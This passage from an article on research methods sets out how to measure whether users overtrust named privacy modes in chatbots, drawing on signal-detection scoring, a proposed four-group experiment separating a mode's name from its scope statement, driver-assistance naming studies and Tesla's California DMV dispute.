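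The results that McCall and colleagues published allow the same calculation with real data. Averaging the five questions about protections and the five about limits gives these scores for people in their second survey who either had to look at the page of questions and answers or never got it:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the page | 0.79 | 0.23 | 1.53 | −0.04 |
| With the page | 0.84 | 0.28 | 1.58 | −0.22 |

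The page seems to have had the opposite effect to the invented notice. People trusted the technology more in every respect but were hardly better at telling what it protects against. This is only suggestive, because the differences are small, and McCall and colleagues tested the questions one at a time and found few significant results.

Researchers can also score each person separately, but z is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1, and such rates are common with only 10 questions of each kind. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of "protected" answers and 1 to the number of questions, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95.

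The formulas assume that people's impressions of protected and unprotected scenarios follow normal curves of equal width. A researcher can check this with the confidence ratings by calculating H and F with only "definitely" counted as a yes, then with "probably" added, and so on, and plotting the pairs as a curve. People who only become warier move along the same curve, while people who understand more move to a higher one. In the invented example, people on the original curve with an F of 0.25 would have an H of 0.73, close to the 0.70 after the first notice.

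An average can hide a serious mistake about one party, so the researcher should also publish the result for every scenario. F depends on which limits the researcher asks about, so the researcher can compare two modes only if the questions about each are equally difficult.

Researchers also can't tell from a low d′ why people are confused. *Many phish in the 𝒞* raises a similar objection to signal detection in phishing research, where a single score mixes the effects of different kinds of persuasion. With a named mode, the cause could be the name, the vendor's text or a poor grasp of how chatbots store data, and finding out requires an experiment.

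### Step 4: changing the name and the statement separately

The fourth step is to assign people at random to one of four versions of the same mode. Two versions have a protective name, such as "Private Chat", and two have a neutral one, such as "Mode B". One version with each name includes a scope statement. Everything else stays the same, including what the mode does, so the right answers don't change. The false-alarm rates might look like this, again with invented figures:

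| | Without a scope statement | With a scope statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Private Chat" | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "Mode B" | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The protective name adds 15 percentage points of overtrust without a statement but only 5 with one, so the statement would have corrected most of the name's effect. If the gap had stayed at 15 points, the vendor would have more reason to change the name. The researcher should also compare hit rates, since a bland name like "Mode B" could make people miss real protections.

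The studies of private browsing never separated the name from the text in this way. The closest precedents are for cars.

### What drivers infer from a name

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested the names of driver-assistance systems that control a car's speed and keep it in its lane, but need the driver to stay attentive. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a nationally representative 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. It covered five names: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. Interviewers gave each driver two of the names, chosen at random, and asked whether various activities would be safe while each system was on. About 800 drivers were asked about each name. The interviewers didn't mention the brands or describe the systems.

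According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Autopilot also had the highest share of people who thought each of the other activities would be safe, including reading a book and texting.

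This is good evidence that a name alone can change what people believe is safe, but it has two weaknesses as a measure of overtrust. Some drivers had presumably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so their answers may reflect the product's reputation as well as the word. An invented name would avoid this. The survey also asked the same questions about systems with different rules. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. Calling hands-off driving unsafe was correct for Autopilot but arguably showed undertrust in Super Cruise.

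Comparing the owners of differently named systems would be worse, because different people buy them. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes an owner survey in which most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Comparing users of Claude's incognito chats with users of ChatGPT's temporary chats would have the same problem.

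Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, solved both problems by giving one system two invented names. They trained 90 drivers to use Super Cruise in a Cadillac with its logos covered. Half learned about it as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility, and half as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do. The AutonoDrive guide showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the video's narrator read the limits quickly in a flat voice. Both versions contained all the important safety information. Participants answered questions after the training, drove on a freeway for about 35 minutes, and then answered many of the same questions again.

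Nearly everyone understood that they had to pay continuous attention, so asking only about this would have found almost no overtrust. But on more specific questions, the AutonoDrive group tended to be more confident that the system could handle situations beyond its abilities, and more willing to do distracting things while using it. Driving the car often didn't remove the difference. In some cases, people became more confident after the drive that the system could handle things it couldn't, perhaps because nothing had gone wrong. Users of a private chat could make the same mistake after months in which nobody asked for their conversations.

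Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so their results can't show how much the name contributed. The four-group experiment would separate the two effects.

### Tesla's names in California

Regulators have acted against misleading names for driver-assistance systems. In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of advertising its cars as if they could drive themselves. After a hearing in July 2025, a judge concluded that the company's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the agency accepted these findings on December 16 but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently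 and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect.

California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 17, 2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving", so one word in the name now states the mode's scope.

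Tesla is still contesting the decision. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports on a complaint dated February 13, in which Tesla objects to being labeled a false advertiser. According to Stocktwits' *Tesla Hits Back At California DMV For Forcing Rebrand*, which cites CNBC, Tesla argues that the DMV never proved that California consumers had misunderstood whether Tesla's cars needed a human driver. There was no sign of a ruling on the complaint by early December 2026.

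The court must decide whether the law requires such proof, but a scored test could provide it. The IIHS survey comes close, though it tested only the name, not Tesla's advertising as a whole. A regulator could show one group of Californians the real advertisement and another group the same advertisement with a neutral name, then ask both groups what the car can do without a driver.

The researcher should record what each person saw, because everyone who uses a private mode sees its name but many never see its scope statement. What each person saw also mattered in a separate case. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that buyers who accused Tesla of false advertising couldn't sue as a class. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that there was no proof they had all seen the same statement on the company's website.

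### Step 5: what people do

The fifth step is to measure behavior, such as what people disclose or whether they take a further precaution. Someone might leave a name out of a question, turn off training, or open the help page before typing. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) asked participants to judge whether each of 40 phishing and genuine emails was malicious, and to choose whether to keep it, throw it away or seek further information. A chat test could likewise let people send a message, remove a detail first, or check who can see it.

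To show that someone acted on overtrust, a researcher needs three facts about that person: they disclosed something, they wanted to keep it from a particular party, and they wrongly believed that the mode stopped that party from seeing it. Disclosure alone isn't enough, since a person may only want to hide a chat from a flatmate, or may know that their employer can read it and not mind. It is best to ask about the second and third facts after the disclosure, since asking beforehand could make people more careful.

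If a scope statement doesn't change behavior, the researcher will want to know why. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) describes a laboratory study that separately measured whether people noticed warnings on a search engine, whether they understood them, and whether they then chose another source. Participants had several ways to find a fact, so they could heed a warning without giving up on the task. A chat test should offer a similar alternative, such as asking the same question without identifying details.

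Measuring behavior takes more people than most of the studies on private modes and encryption had. For two groups of equal size, an approximate formula for the number of people needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who disclose something in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

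| Fall in the share who disclose | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 30% | About 90 |
| From 50% to 40% | About 385 |
| From 50% to 45% | About 1,560 |

In a study with about 30 people per group, like the trial of the TextLight app, a share of 50% would have to fall to about 18% for the study to have the same chance of detecting the drop.

A study needs even more participants when some people don't read the statement. Suppose a statement lowers disclosure by 10 points among people who read it, but only a third do. The average fall is then about 3.3 points, and detecting it takes roughly 3,500 people per group. Comparing only the readers with the other group would take fewer people, but readers may have been more careful to begin with. Excluding people who fail comprehension checks causes a similar problem.

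The four-group experiment also needs a larger sample to test whether a statement weakens the effect of a name. Detecting a 10-point change in that effect takes about twice as many people per group as detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, or about 3,100 people in total. Only a vendor could easily observe that many people using a real chatbot, much as Google observed Chrome users when it hid company names from 1% of them. An independent researcher could run the belief test with far fewer people, because each person answers many questions.

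### Protecting the participants

An experiment on overtrust can cause the harm it is meant to measure, because someone might disclose a secret after being shown the more reassuring name. Singer and Jenness gave neither group false information, and a researcher rode in the car to watch for unsafe behavior. A chat experiment is safest if it first tests beliefs with an invented product. A test in a real product should compare the current name with a more modest one, and the current text with clearer text, so that nobody gets less information than before.

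Researchers can count sensitive disclosures without collecting them. Software on the participant's device could check whether a message contains a health detail or an address and send back only "yes" or "no". An ethics board should review the plan, and participants should give consent and be able to withdraw. Participants will probably be more guarded if they know their disclosures are being measured, and researchers should report this as a limitation instead of hiding the measurement. Role-playing avoids real disclosures but removes people's reasons to be careful. At the end, researchers should give everyone the right answers, because a participant who leaves with a false belief about a real product could act on it later.

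### Severity and repeat tests

Some false beliefs are more dangerous than others, so a researcher can weight each unprotected scenario by severity. To get the weighted average, multiply each weight by the share of people who got that scenario wrong, add the results, and divide by the sum of the weights. Suppose 60% of people wrongly think a mode stops a court order and 20% wrongly think it ignores existing memories. The plain average is 40%. If the court order has a weight of 4 and the memories a weight of 1, the weighted average is 52%.

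The weights are a judgment, and a scenario rated 4 isn't necessarily four times as harmful as one rated 1. The researcher should choose the weights before seeing the answers, publish the unweighted figure too, and check whether other reasonable weights change the conclusion. With weights of 2 and 1, the example gives 47%. Researchers can sometimes start from the vendor's own documents. For workplaces that use Lockdown Mode, for example, OpenAI rates any use of an untrusted app as high risk and reading from a trusted app as medium risk.

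The test also needs repeating, because products change and people forget. If a vendor extends its retention period from 3 days to 30, a user who correctly believed that the company would have no copy after a week is now wrong, and F rises even though nobody's beliefs have changed. OpenAI revised its help pages for temporary chat and Lockdown Mode in late 2026, so a researcher should save a dated copy of the documents behind each answer key. Repeating the scenarios whose answers haven't changed lets researchers compare one test with the next.

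Singer and Jenness describe an earlier study by Beggiato and colleagues that gives a reason to retest users even when the product stays the same. Fifteen people learned how adaptive cruise control works, then drove the same route with it 10 times over two months. They tended to forget limits they never encountered on the road. Users of a private chat rarely encounter its limits, so a test a few minutes after they read the scope statement will probably overstate what they remember a month later.

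### Why a trust questionnaire isn't enough

Asking people to rate how far they trust a mode, or how safe they feel using it, doesn't measure overtrust, though it would be much simpler, because the ratings don't compare people's trust with what the mode does. Suppose two people both rate their trust in temporary chat at four out of five. The first knows that it keeps conversations out of the history and out of training, and cares about no other protection. Only the second overtrusts the mode, because they think that no court or employer can ever see the conversations.

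In an experiment described by Singer and Jenness, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 drivers one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: an accurate one, one that left out possible problems, and one that added problems that didn't exist. At first, people who had read the accurate description or the one that left out problems trusted the system more than those who had read about imaginary problems, so high trust didn't show that someone had been misled. After three drives in a simulator over six weeks, the people whose description had left out problems trusted the system least. A company that oversells a mode may lose trust once users discover its limits, but users of a private chat may not discover them until someone else has read the conversation.

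General ratings can also miss changes in what people know. In the surveys by McCall and colleagues, naming a threat barely changed safety ratings, although it made people better at recognizing protection against that threat.

Trust ratings still help predict how people will behave. In a German simulator study by Körber and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness also describe, people who had read material meant to increase their trust in an automated car looked away from the road for longer. They also responded more slowly when the car handed back control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash. A researcher could include one trust question alongside the scenarios to check whether people with a high F also rely on the mode more.
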